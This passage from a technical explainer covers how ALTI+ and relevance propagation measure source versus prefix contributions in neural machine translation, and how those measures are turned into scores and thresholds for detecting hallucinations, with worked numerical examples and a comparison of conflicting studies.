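In the last term, $C^{l}_{t\leftarrow e}$ holds the contributions of the encoder outputs in layer *l*, and multiplying by $C^{\text{enc}}$ traces them back to the source tokens. The term before it carries forward the source information that the prefix positions had already absorbed, with $C^{l}_{t\leftarrow y}$ holding the contributions of those positions. In the first layer there is nothing to carry forward. The contributions of the prefix tokens themselves are the product of the prefix matrices:

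$$R_{t\leftarrow y}=C^{L}_{y}\,C^{L-1}_{y}\cdots C^{1}_{y}$$

At every step, the source and prefix contributions add up to one. The source contribution introduced in the first section, $R_t(\text{source})$, is the sum of the source tokens' contributions.

ALTI+ credits information to the input token it came from, whatever route it took through the model. Suppose the position of *room* receives information about *Zimmer* in the first decoder layer, and the position predicting *clean* receives it from that position in the second. ALTI+ credits that information to *Zimmer*. But *room* is also an input to the decoder, and the information it supplies as an input counts as prefix, even though the model wrote *room* because of *Zimmer*. The source can therefore influence a translation more than its shares at later steps suggest.

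### A worked prediction

In a small example, the source has two tokens, *Zimmer* and *sauber*, and a two-layer decoder is about to choose the first word of the translation. In Ferrando and colleagues' models, the decoder starts from the end-of-sentence token. This token counts as part of the prefix, so the prefix here has one token, which receives the residual's whole share in each layer.

Suppose that the encoder matrix is

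$$C^{\text{enc}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

In the first decoder layer, the two encoder outputs contribute 0.3 and 0.1, and the residual contributes 0.6. Tracing the encoder outputs back to the source tokens gives

$$R^1=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.27&0.13\end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, the encoder outputs contribute 0.2 each and the residual again contributes 0.6. The new source information is

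$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.22&0.18\end{pmatrix}$$

The residual also passes on 60% of what the first layer had collected, so

$$R^2=0.6\begin{pmatrix}0.27&0.13\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.22&0.18\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.382&0.258\end{pmatrix}$$

*Zimmer* and *sauber* have shares of 0.382 and 0.258, which sum to a source contribution of 0.64. The prefix token has the remaining 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6).

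Now suppose the decoder hardly uses the source, and the encoder outputs contribute only 0.1 in total in each layer. The residual is then 0.9, and the source contribution is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19. The prefix contributes the remaining 0.81.

### Why depth raises the source share

In both examples, the prefix's share is the product of the residual shares. If the source contributes a share *s* in every layer and at every prefix position, the prefix keeps $(1-s)^L$ after *L* decoder layers, and the source contribution is

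$$1-(1-s)^L$$

This formula and the figures below come from applying the ALTI+ recursion to invented inputs. Ferrando and colleagues do not report these results. The figures compare a decoder that takes 10% from the source in each layer with one that takes 40%.

| Decoder layers | Source contribution, s = 0.1 | Source contribution, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
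| 24 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

If a decoder uses the source equally weakly in every layer, its total source contribution rises from 0.47 with six layers to 0.72 with 12. A total of 0.5 would be high for such a decoder with six layers but very low with 12. Raw source contributions are therefore not comparable across models of different depth, and a threshold chosen for one model may be useless for another. Comparing translations from the same model avoids this problem, although in a very deep decoder the values might all be close to 1.

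Deeper models may compensate by taking less from other tokens in each layer. In the encoders that Kobayashi and colleagues studied, other tokens contributed 37% per layer in the two-layer BERT-tiny but only 15% in the 24-layer BERT-large. That reduction would not cancel the effect of depth, since 37% compounds to 60% over two layers and 15% compounds to 98% over 24. But these figures are for encoder self-attention, and cross-attention may behave differently.

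Source contributions from a real model can also be similar for a hallucination and a correct translation. Facebook Research's *ALTI+*, the documentation for a software version of the method, gives an example of a hallucination by a German–English model, which translated a sentence praising a breakfast buffet as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The source has 12 tokens and the prefix has nine, including the start token, so the output is a table with 21 columns and a row for each of the nine predicted tokens. The average source contribution was 0.40, compared with 0.47 when the developers gave the same model a correct translation to score. According to a comment in the code, the expected value is about 0.5 or more, which is higher than both averages.

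### Comparing contributions with human alignments

Ferrando and colleagues first checked whether the contributions identify the right source words. They used 508 German–English sentence pairs in which annotators had marked corresponding words, such as *Zimmer* and *room*. For each word of the translation, the source token with the largest cross-attention contribution should be the one the annotators chose. A lower alignment error rate means closer agreement with the annotators. The researchers took contributions from the fifth of six decoder layers because earlier work had found that the next-to-last layer matches source and target words best. The figures are averages over five training runs.

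| Measure of contribution | Alignment error rate |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 |
| Vector lengths | 41.4 |
| Vector lengths with residual connection and layer normalisation | 42.5 |
| ALTI+ contributions | 38.8 |

Accounting for vector length improved results by 6.3 points, and the distance measure added another 2.6. Results varied by about 1 to 2 points between training runs, so the gain from the distance measure is fairly small.

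The error rate depends much more on whether source tokens are matched to the word the decoder has just read or to the word it will write next. When a decoder reads *a* and is about to write *student*, its early layers attend mostly to *ein*, the source of *a*, and its later layers to *Schüler*, the source of *student*. When Kobayashi and colleagues matched source tokens to the word just read, the error rate in the second layer was 29.8 for attention weights and 25.0 for vector lengths, not far from the 21.0 of GIZA++, a program designed for word alignment.

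These better alignments do not explain the translation better. As Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) point out in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, the alignments show how the decoder represents a word it already has, so they reveal less about how the source influenced the next word.

The alignment test also cannot check the total source share, which is what matters for hallucinations, because it depends only on which source token contributes most. If we divided every source contribution by ten and added the difference to the residual, the alignments would be unchanged, but a source share of 0.4 would become 0.04. The test also covers only one layer, so it does not check the multiplication across layers. In the ALTI+ study, Ferrando and colleagues checked the total directly only on hallucinations they provoked by disturbing the prefix, where the source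 contribution fell.

### Attention to the end-of-sentence token

Attention weights score badly on alignment mainly because they wrongly align many words of the translation with the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop. These mistakes made up 60.6% of alignment errors in the best layer of the German–English model that Ferrando and Costa-jussà analysed.

They found that the value vectors of the end-of-sentence token had almost zero length. In one of their five trained models, this was true of the full stop instead. When most of the attention goes to such a token, cross-attention adds almost nothing, and the residual connection passes on the prefix information nearly unchanged.

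The words treated this way were mostly ones a reader could guess from the preceding text. In a sentence from the European Parliament, they included *gentlemen* after *ladies and*, *by* after *begin*, and *for* after *thanking*. To check whether the prefix mattered more for such words, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a little random noise to either the source vectors or the prefix vectors and measured how much the next word's probability varied. Noise in the prefix had a large effect on *gentlemen*, while the first fragment of the rare surname *Burtone* depended almost entirely on the source.

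ALTI+ shows the same pattern. In an example that Ferrando and colleagues plotted, the end-of-sentence token had large attention weights but contributed almost nothing. They also found that the more attention a decoder position gave to this token, the more the residual contributed. This correlation was high in almost every layer, especially the last ones. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because ALTI+ computes contributions from the same near-zero vectors. When most of the attention weight goes to such a vector, the residual's share has to be large. The noise experiment is more convincing because it tests how the model's predictions respond to changes in its inputs.

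A hallucinating model that directs nearly all its attention to the end-of-sentence token may therefore be translating from the prefix alone. But a model also relies on the prefix when it correctly writes *gentlemen*, so a low source contribution for a single word is weak evidence of a hallucination.

### Whether the shares are faithful

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with human alignments and faithful if it reflects what the model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) stresses that an explanation can have either property without the other. In the parliamentary sentence, an annotator would probably link *gentlemen* to *Kollegen*. If the model wrote *gentlemen* because it had just written *ladies and*, a faithful method should attribute most of the prediction to the prefix. The source contributions would then be small, and the largest might fall on any source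 token, which the alignment test could count as an error.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* that alignment error also cannot assess an explanation for a target word that corresponds to no source word. In a fully detached hallucination, few if any content words have a source counterpart, so human alignments are almost no help in the cases a detector is supposed to find.

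Li and colleagues proposed testing how well an explanation predicts the model's behaviour. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) took a related approach in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, feeding contribution maps computed from existing translation models into the attention mechanism of a smaller student model. If a map captures how the original model connects source and target, it should help the student produce the right translation. Maps based on attention, on Value Zeroing (described below) and on one gradient method helped most across three language pairs. They do not list ALTI+ among the methods they compared.

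Their test has its own bias. They computed the maps from the finished translation, so a map can carry information about words the student has not yet generated. They also found that the most helpful maps were those another Transformer could most easily learn to reproduce. The test may therefore favour maps that are easy for a Transformer to use over maps that are faithful.

The most direct evidence on ALTI's faithfulness comes from encoders that classify text or fill in missing words, and it is mixed. ALTI did well in the removal tests on classifiers. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) reports a less favourable result from a test in which BERT had to choose the grammatically correct word for a gap, such as *do* or *does* in "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne." The correlation between ALTI's scores and the effect of blanking out each word was 0.17 for the original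 BERT and 0.19 after further training on the task. Plain vector lengths, a simpler measure, reached 0.19 and 0.14 respectively, so ALTI had no clear advantage.

Value Zeroing, which the study introduces, sets one token's value vector to zero in a layer and measures how much the layer's final output changes. Its correlations were 0.26 and 0.31. None of these correlations is high. Each sentence also contained a single decisive word, whereas a translation model has to combine information from many words.

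### What the calculation leaves out

Value Zeroing covers the feed-forward network in each layer, which ALTI and ALTI+ omit. Ferrando and colleagues tried adding the layer normalisation that follows this network, but not the network itself, and found that it made almost no difference on film reviews. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* gives a reason to think the omission matters. When the calculation stopped after the attention block and its normalisation, vector lengths suggested that BERT made little use of the word that determined the grammar, such as *pictures* in the example. Yet BERT answered 96% of the grammar questions correctly, so it must have been using that word. Value Zeroing, which covers the whole layer, did show the word's influence. If feed-forward networks in a translation decoder strengthen or weaken source information in a similar way, ALTI+ will give the wrong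 balance between source and prefix.

ALTI+ also treats the attention weights as fixed, even though the model computes them from the tokens. Suppose *war* causes the decoder to attend to *sauber* but adds little to the resulting vector. ALTI+ then credits *sauber*, although the decoder might have attended elsewhere without *war*.

ALTI+ stops its calculation before the model turns its last vector into probabilities, so, like rollout, it gives the same shares to every word the model could choose at a given step. The source contribution estimates how much source information reached the final vector, but the model could still have used that information to choose the wrong word.

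## Turning token shares into a score and a threshold

ALTI+ produces a table of shares, but a detector needs a single number to compare with a threshold. Several methods reduce the table to a number, and they detect different errors.

Suppose a model translates *Das Zimmer war sauber* as *The room was upstairs*, hallucinating *upstairs* and omitting *sauber*. The shares below are invented. Each row adds up to less than 1 because the rest belongs to the target prefix.

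| Output token | *Das* | *Zimmer* | *war* | *sauber* | Source total | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The* | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| *room* | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| *was* | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| *upstairs* | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Column total | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.80 | |

A real table also has columns for punctuation and the end-of-sentence token, and their shares count towards the source total.

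### Scores for sentences and words

The usual sentence score is the average source contribution. Dale and colleagues average it over all the output tokens:

$$\bar{R}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{S}r_{t,s}$$

Here $r_{t,s}$ is the share of source token *s* in the prediction of output token *t*, where the source sentence has *S* tokens and the output has *T*. In the example, the score is 1.80 / 4 = 0.45, although one word in four is a hallucination.

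The row totals identify *upstairs* as the word responsible, because its total is only 0.20. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced the NLLB translation models for 200 languages, uses these totals to examine offensive words added in translation. The word *idiots* had a source contribution of 0.35 and another offensive word had 0.20, which suggests that both were hallucinated. A third had 0.68, with clear contributions from the source word *Penceya*, so it was probably a mistranslation. In an accurate translation, *Nazis* had 0.77. The score may help distinguish hallucinations from mistranslations, but a mistranslated word can score almost as high as a correct one.

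In *HalOmi*, Dale and colleagues give a word with several tokens the score of its worst token. This penalises long words, because a token that completes a word tends to have a low source contribution. If a model writes *spotless* as *spot* and *less*, with contributions of 0.50 and 0.25, the word scores 0.25, not far above the score for *upstairs*.

They also use the largest share that any single source token has in a prediction, which is high when the model draws mainly on one source word. In the example, *room* scores nine times as high as *upstairs* on this measure, but only three times as high on the row total. The largest share can also reveal a word whose row total is normal but spread thinly across the source, such as 0.60 made up of 0.05 from each of 12 tokens. But it depends on how the tokeniser splits the source. The German–English model in Facebook Research's example splits *Frühstückbüffet*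 into four tokens. If the decoder drew equally on all four, a combined share of 0.40 would give a largest share of only 0.10.

Omissions are easier to find in the columns. The column total for *sauber* is 0.20, half that of *war*, the next lowest. *HalOmi* introduces a transposed score, ALTIᵀ, which measures how much the model used each source token and averages over the source tokens. If we measure use by the column total, the sentence score in the example is 0.45 again, because we are adding up the same table. The two averages differ only in what we divide by:

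$$\text{ALTI}^{T}=\frac{T}{S}\,\bar{R}$$

With column totals, the sentence score therefore reveals an omission mainly when it shortens the translation. If the model had stopped after *The room*, the average source contribution would have been 0.60, but the transposed score would have been 0.30. The transposed score can't show that *upstairs* replaced *sauber*. Averaging the largest share in each column would be more sensitive to this, since *sauber* never contributes more than 0.05. To find the omitted word, we have to check each column separately, as Dale and colleagues do in their word-level tests.

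They also combined row totals and largest shares with log-probabilities in a logistic regression, a simple model that learns how much weight to give each score. They used the same combination for all languages.

### How averaging hides partial hallucinations

The following figures are illustrative. If correctly translated tokens have a source contribution of 0.5 and hallucinated ones 0.2, the average for a 20-token translation is:

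| Hallucinated tokens | Average source contribution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.425 |
| 10 | 0.350 |
| 15 | 0.275 |
| 20 | 0.200 |

With a threshold of 0.30, the detector would flag a 20-token translation only if at least 14 of its tokens were hallucinated. Five hallucinated tokens, enough for a made-up hotel location, would lower the average by just 0.075. In a ten-token translation, five would lower the average to 0.35.

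Dale and colleagues suggest that the score worked better on full hallucinations than on hallucinations in general because of averaging. In the German–English collection, the scores of strongly detached hallucinations formed two clusters, one close to the scores of full hallucinations and the other close to those of ordinary errors. Averaging would produce this pattern if some of these translations were mostly hallucinated and others only partly, but Dale and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

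Using the lowest word score instead of the average would avoid dilution but cause many false alarms. Correct translations often contain words that the prefix makes predictable, such as *gentlemen* after *ladies and*. If each correct word had a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, independently of the others, 64% of correct 20-word translations would contain at least one such word. One compromise is the lowest average over a few consecutive tokens. In the illustration, five hallucinated tokens in a row would score 0.20 regardless of the translation's length, while a single predictable word would matter less.

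### The stopes toolkit

Facebook Research's version of ALTI+ is part of stopes, an open-source translation toolkit. One function takes a source sentence and a translation and returns the table of shares. Another turns the table into 18 scores. The documentation names only `avg_sc`, the average source contribution, so users have to look up the other 17 in the code.

In the documentation's breakfast-buffet example, the wrong translation scores only slightly lower (0.403) than the correct one (0.473). Raising the source contribution of two of the wrong translation's nine tokens by 0.32 each would close the gap. A threshold of 0.50, roughly what the developers expect, would flag both translations, and a threshold of 0.40 would flag neither.

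Dilution may explain part of this. The German sentence describes the buffet as *sehr gut und vielseitig* ("very good and varied"), and the output describes the staff as "very friendly and helpful". The model may well have taken *very* and *and* from the source, along with the general shape of the sentence. If the source contribution were 0.2 instead of 0.5 for only *staff*, *friendly* and *helpful*, the average would fall by 0.10, close to the gap in the example.

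The model also didn't generate the correct translation itself, so 0.473 may not be typical of its own good translations. Dale and colleagues compute their scores with the model that produced the translation. If another model scored the same text, the result would show how that model would have used the source.

### Fixed thresholds and thresholds from data

A fixed threshold can easily fall in the middle of the ordinary scores. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) used an NLLB model to translate 472,991 English template sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", into 164 languages. They considered an output word much more likely to be a hallucination if its source contribution was below 0.40, but the mean source contribution over all output words was 0.39. Among words that translated the descriptor (*disabled* in the example),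 54% of the toxic ones and 45% of the non-toxic ones were below the threshold.

Costa-jussà and colleagues got somewhat further by adding a second condition, that the translation of the descriptor change a lot when they changed the noun in the template. The two conditions together flagged 11.0% of all translations and 22.3% of the toxic ones. Only 0.60% of the flagged translations had a toxic rendering of the descriptor, compared with 0.30% overall, so reviewers would have to read about 170 flagged translations to find one. The rule would therefore be a poor detection method, but they say it is not meant as one and is intended to help explain toxicity.

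In their study of multilingual models, Guerreiro and colleagues derived each model's threshold from data. They scored the model's translations on standard benchmarks in high-resource languages, where they expected it to do well, and set the threshold at the lowest 0.02% of scores. To reduce false alarms further, they dropped flagged translations that reached the top 10% of benchmark scores on either LaBSE or CometKiwi, a newer quality estimator in the COMET family.

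Guerreiro and colleagues applied each model's threshold to all translation directions, which makes it possible to compare hallucination rates between them. M2M's source contributions were lower when translating out of English and for low-resource languages, which they interpret as greater detachment from the source. But correct translations might also score lower in these directions, and a common threshold would then flag too many of them. For everyday use, it is safer to set a threshold for each direction.

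Thresholds don't transfer between models either. SMaLL100, a smaller model trained to imitate M2M, has three decoder layers instead of 12, yet its source contributions were consistently higher than M2M's. One reason may be that SMaLL100 places the target-language tag in the encoder's input, so ALTI+ would count the tag's share as part of the source.

### Setting a threshold in practice

The procedure below adapts this approach to a single model and direction. The volumes in it are invented.

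1. Collect translations that are known to be good, from the same model and settings and the same kind of text that the detector will have to handle. Human checking is best, but automatic filters can produce a larger collection. To obtain reference translations for a different detector, Dale and colleagues translated a million sentences from each language. They removed any translation in the worst 20% for length ratio, Seq-Logprob or sentence similarity, which left about 600,000 per direction.
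2. Score the good translations and choose a percentile that fits the review budget. If a service translates 50,000 sentences a day and reviewers can read 250, the budget is 0.5%. With 10,000 good translations, the threshold is the 50th lowest score. A limit of 0.02%, as Guerreiro and colleagues used, would depend on only two sentences from this collection, so a strict threshold needs a much larger one.
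3. Try the threshold on live text. More than 0.5% of translations may fall below it if the text is harder or contains hallucinations, and the threshold may then have to come down to stay within the budget.
4. Check short sentences, names and copied text separately.

The percentile controls roughly how many good translations the reviewers will see. To find out how many hallucinations the detector catches, the service also needs examples that people have labelled as hallucinations.

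A separate threshold for short sentences would help, because an average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many. If token scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 and vary independently, the standard deviation of the average is 0.087 for three tokens and 0.027 for 30. The lowest scores would then come mostly from short sentences, even if the model translated them correctly. In *HalOmi*, for example, some detectors flagged a correct translation of the exclamation "Jeez". Dale and colleagues point out that very short sentences are unusual in NLLB's training data and that the model often translates them with low confidence.

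Names often consist of several tokens, and once the model has written the first, it may be able to predict the rest from the prefix alone. The worst-token rule can then make a correct name look like a hallucination. Testing the rule on good translations with many names will show how often this happens.

Checking for a low source contribution is unlikely to catch sentences that the model copied instead of translating, because the model is presumably drawing on the source when it copies. Guerreiro and colleagues found that their detection method missed some copies of the source and some output in the wrong language. Comparing the source with the translation is a simpler way to find copies, as long as the comparison ignores web addresses and product codes, which should stay the same.

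Repetition can also be checked from the text alone. Guerreiro and colleagues counted how often the most frequent four-word sequence appeared in each translation, and did the same for its source. They treated a poor translation as an oscillatory hallucination if its count exceeded the source's by at least two.

### Access and computing cost

ALTI+ requires the model's weights and its activations, which are the vectors and attention weights the model computes for each sentence. The stopes example needs the model file, its vocabulary, its tokeniser and fairseq, the library that runs the model. A service that returns only text is not enough, so Guerreiro and colleagues left ChatGPT out of their ALTI+ analysis.

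Facebook Research's documentation gives no running times for ALTI+, but the calculation shows that the most demanding step is computing a separate vector for every pair of tokens in each layer. The model can process a finished translation in a single pass, without generating it again. For a 20-token source sentence and the base Transformer, each encoder layer has 400 vectors of 512 numbers, or 204,800 numbers, compared with 3,200 attention weights. Doubling the sentence length multiplies both figures by four. Seq-Logprob needs only one number per output token.

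ALTI+ is still cheaper than relevance propagation, and Dale and colleagues chose it for that reason.

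## Relevance propagation and hallucinations provoked by perturbation

Relevance propagation, which Voita and colleagues used to introduce source contribution, has produced evidence both for and against the idea that hallucinations have a low source contribution.

### Passing a prediction backwards

ALTI+ follows information upwards from the input tokens, while relevance propagation starts at the top. Suppose the decoder has read *The room was* and is about to write *clean*. Just before the final softmax, every word in the vocabulary has a raw score, its logit. The method treats the logit of the highest-scoring word as a fixed amount of relevance and passes it down through the network. Each neuron (one number in a layer's vector) receives relevance from the neurons above it and hands all of it on to the neurons that fed it. The total therefore stays the same at every layer, which is the conservation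 rule:

$$f=\cdots=\sum_i R_i^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\cdots=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

Here *f* is the logit, $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron *i* in layer *l*, and layer 1 is the input. A token's relevance is the sum of the relevances of all the numbers in its input vector.

Conservation fixes the total but leaves open how a neuron should divide its relevance. Voita and colleagues use the alpha-beta rule, which comes from image recognition. If neuron *i* has the value $x_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to neuron *j*, it contributes $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$. The rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

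$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=R_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j^{+}}+\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{z_j^{-}}\right),\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

In this formula, $z_{ij}^{+}$ equals $z_{ij}$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. $z_j^{+}$ is the sum of all positive contributions to neuron *j*, including its learned constant if that is positive. $z_{ij}^{-}$ and $z_j^{-}$ are defined the same way for negative contributions.

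Suppose three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron with a relevance of 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the inputs receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With α = β = ½, they receive 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, so the input with the negative contribution gets the largest share. Voita and colleagues chose α = 1 and β = 0 because the patterns from the other setting looked unreasonable when they plotted the contributions. With their choice, a source word that counted against *clean* receives no relevance for that influence.

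The rule covers linear steps, including those in the feed-forward networks, and relevance passes unchanged through simple activation functions. Softmax, layer normalisation and residual connections need something else. For these, Voita and colleagues use a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus its slope in each direction:

$$z_{ij}=\frac{1}{n}f(\hat{x})+\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\,(x_i-\hat{x}_i)$$

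The reference point $\hat{x}$ is the zero vector, and *n* is the number of inputs. The alpha-beta rule then uses the resulting $z_{ij}$. Relevance propagates through the softmax, so some of it reaches the vectors that determined the attention weights.

### Why the shares add up to one

In a decoder layer, some relevance continues down through the decoder towards the prefix, and some passes through cross-attention into the encoder. Suppose a two-layer decoder starts with a relevance of 1, and the upper layer sends 0.40 to the encoder. The lower layer receives the remaining 0.60 and sends 0.15 of it to the encoder, which leaves 0.45 for the prefix tokens. The encoder then distributes its total of 0.55 among the source tokens. Relevance is therefore conserved across the source and prefix together, though not within each decoder layer. Dividing by the logit normalizes the contributions so that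 they sum to 1.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that the rules used by Voita and colleagues do not conserve relevance in attention layers, and that a separate normalisation step restores the total. The shares then add up to one by construction, but if the rules lost more relevance on one path than on another, rescaling would not correct the imbalance.

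Later variants have not removed the difficulty. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that a simpler gradient-based method breaks conservation in attention heads and layer normalisation. It therefore treats the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants, much as ALTI+ does. A newer variant, AttnLRP, sends relevance through the softmax again. *HiLRP* (2026) compared these approaches in image models and found that AttnLRP retained 0.29 of the relevance, while fixing the attention weights retained 0.82. Conservation also does not guarantee a unique answer. According to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), AttnLRP can assign different relevance in two networks that compute the same function if they multiply in a different order.

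### Assumptions and cost compared with ALTI+

| | ALTI+ | Relevance propagation as in Voita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | The decoder's last vector | The logit of the highest-scoring word |
| Attention weights | Fixed | Relevance also passes through the softmax |
| Feed-forward networks | Omitted | Included |
| Contributions against the output | Can be clipped to zero | Receive no relevance |
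| First word of the translation | The start token has a share | The source has the whole share |

Relevance propagation has the advantage of covering more of the network and explaining a particular word. But because of the difference in the last row, a source contribution of 0.5 means different things under the two methods, even for the same model.

There is little evidence on which method is more accurate. Arras and colleagues compared relevance propagation with ALTI-Logit, a later relative of ALTI that does explain a particular word, by checking whether each method gave the highest score to the subject of a verb. On a scale where 1 means that the subject always ranked first, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 and relevance propagation 0.71 in the small GPT-2 model. In Llama 3.2 1B, AttnLRP scored 0.81, ALTI-Logit 0.62 and the older form of relevance propagation 0.53. They could not explain why the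 order changed. They left out Voita and colleagues' version of relevance propagation, partly because earlier work had found it numerically unstable.

ALTI-Logit and relevance propagation take similar amounts of computation for one prediction. ALTI-Logit needs two forward passes through the model, and relevance propagation needs one forward and one backward pass. But a translation has many predictions, and relevance propagation has to start again from the logit of each one, whereas ALTI+ computes the contributions for all positions together. When Xu and colleagues built a detector on relevance propagation, they had to limit the computation by cutting source sentences off at 40 tokens and following relevance back through only the ten most recent target tokens.

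### Disturbing the target prefix

Voita and colleagues trained a base Transformer on one million English–French sentence pairs and averaged source contributions over 1,000 test pairs that all had the same source length and the same target length (for example, 20 and 23 tokens). In ordinary translation, the source contribution fell as the target prefix grew and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million pairs, generally had higher source contributions.

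Researchers imitated hallucination by shuffling the French sentences so that the model received an English sentence with the beginning of an unrelated French one. Source contribution was much lower than with the correct French prefix at every position, even when the unrelated prefix was only one token long.

This experiment shows how the model reacts to a misleading prefix, but it involves no hallucinations. Voita and colleagues supplied the unrelated words themselves and measured the influences on the model's top-ranked next token. If half a French sentence about an election is already in place, the most sensible continuation depends mainly on that prefix.

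A second experiment links the measure more closely to hallucination through exposure bias. During training, a translation model usually sees only correct prefixes, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. Minimum risk training avoids this mismatch by scoring whole translations that the model generates, and earlier work had found that it reduces hallucinations. Of the models Voita and colleagues compared, the one trained this way had the highest source contribution when it read random prefixes. Replacing 10% of the target tokens with random ones during training also raised source contribution, while doing the same to source tokens lowered it. These results fit the low source contribution hypothesis, although the researchers did not measure how often their own models hallucinated.

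Ferrando and colleagues used ALTI+ to study cases closer to real hallucinations. They added an "unknown word" token to the prefix of their German–English model and let it generate a translation. They counted the result as a hallucination if the translation scored at least 20 BLEU without the token and at most 3 with it. The source contribution fell in these cases, and they concluded that the model largely ignores the source when it hallucinates. The BLEU condition ensures that the translation collapsed, but garbled text can also score that low, and they do not say how many cases met the condition.

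### Disturbing the source

Xu and colleagues perturbed the source and left the prefix unchanged. They took 50,000 sentence pairs from the training data of an English–Chinese model and altered the English side by deleting characters at random, capitalising the first letters of random words, or inserting a random token at the start. In one example, misspellings caused the model to translate a passage about the group Republicans Abroad as a statement that the administrators of a comments page may keep or delete any comment.

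They kept a pair if the original translation scored above 30 BLEU against the reference and the new translation scored below 3 BLEU against the original. They also removed outputs that copied the source. This left 623 pairs from misspelling, 270 from capitalisation and 1,307 from insertion. Each pair consists of a normal translation and a hallucination that the model produced freely.

Averaged over these pairs, the hallucinations had a source contribution about 0.1 higher than the normal translations. Xu and colleagues concluded that the low source contribution hypothesis does not hold for hallucinations that a model generates itself.

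### Why the results conflict

| | Voita and colleagues | Ferrando and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language pair | English–French | German–English | English–Chinese |
| Disturbed input | Prefix | Prefix | Source |
| Output | Forced prefix | Generated after an inserted token | Generated freely |
| Attribution method | Relevance propagation | ALTI+ | Relevance propagation |
| Check for hallucination | None | BLEU | BLEU |
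| Source contribution | Lower | Lower | About 0.1 higher |

The attribution method is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues followed the propagation rules of Voita and colleagues but got the opposite result, while Ferrando and colleagues got the same result as Voita and colleagues with a different method. Still, none of the three groups ran both methods on the same hallucinations, and the methods can disagree considerably. According to ALTI+, the source's end-of-sentence token contributes almost nothing to cross-attention, but when Voita and colleagues used relevance propagation, it influenced the translation more than any other source token. Xu and colleagues attributed about 11% of the source contribution to it in 30-token sentences, more than three times an equal share. Part of the gap may arise because the ALTI+ finding concerns the encoder's output at that position,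 while relevance propagation traces influence back to the input token, which can also affect the encoder's output at other positions.

Xu and colleagues suggest that forced prefixes may be the cause, since real model output differs from a random sentence, but they did not test this. Voita and colleagues found that source contribution was higher when their model continued its own translation than when it continued a human one, so the origin of the prefix does matter. But the prefix's origin can't explain the 0.1 difference, because the model freely generated both the hallucinations and the normal translations in that comparison.

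A simpler explanation is that the disturbance itself changed the measurements. In all three experiments, the input that the researchers altered, whether prefix or source, gained influence. An unusual token might gain influence whether or not the model hallucinates. Checking this would require disturbed sentences that the model still translated well. Xu and colleagues compared hallucinations from disturbed sources only with translations of clean ones, and Ferrando and colleagues compared sentences with and without the inserted token, so neither result separates the effect of the disturbance from that of hallucination.

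Nobody has tested the effect of the language pair either. Results from one English–Chinese model with damaged input are therefore too little evidence to conclude that the hypothesis fails on real hallucinations. The three experiments do show that a change in source contribution can depend on how the researchers provoked the hallucination, so natural hallucinations are a better test.

### Concentrated and unchanging contributions

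Although the total did not fall, Xu and colleagues found that hallucinations differed in how the source contribution was distributed. Their first symptom is concentration on a few source tokens. To measure it, they calculate a normalised contribution for each source token:

$$\bar{R}(x_i)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{n\,R_t(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}R_t(x_j)}$$

Here *n* is the number of source tokens and *T* the number of output tokens. Dividing by the total at each step removes any effect of a high or low overall source contribution, and multiplying by *n* makes the average over the tokens equal to 1. The high-contribution ratio is then the fraction of source tokens above a threshold $\lambda_0$:

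$$r(\lambda_0)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[\bar{R}(x_i)>\lambda_0\right]$$

If four source tokens have normalised contributions of 1.3, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, all of them exceed a threshold of 0.7, so the ratio is 1. If the contributions are 2.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, only the first exceeds the threshold, so the ratio is 0.25.

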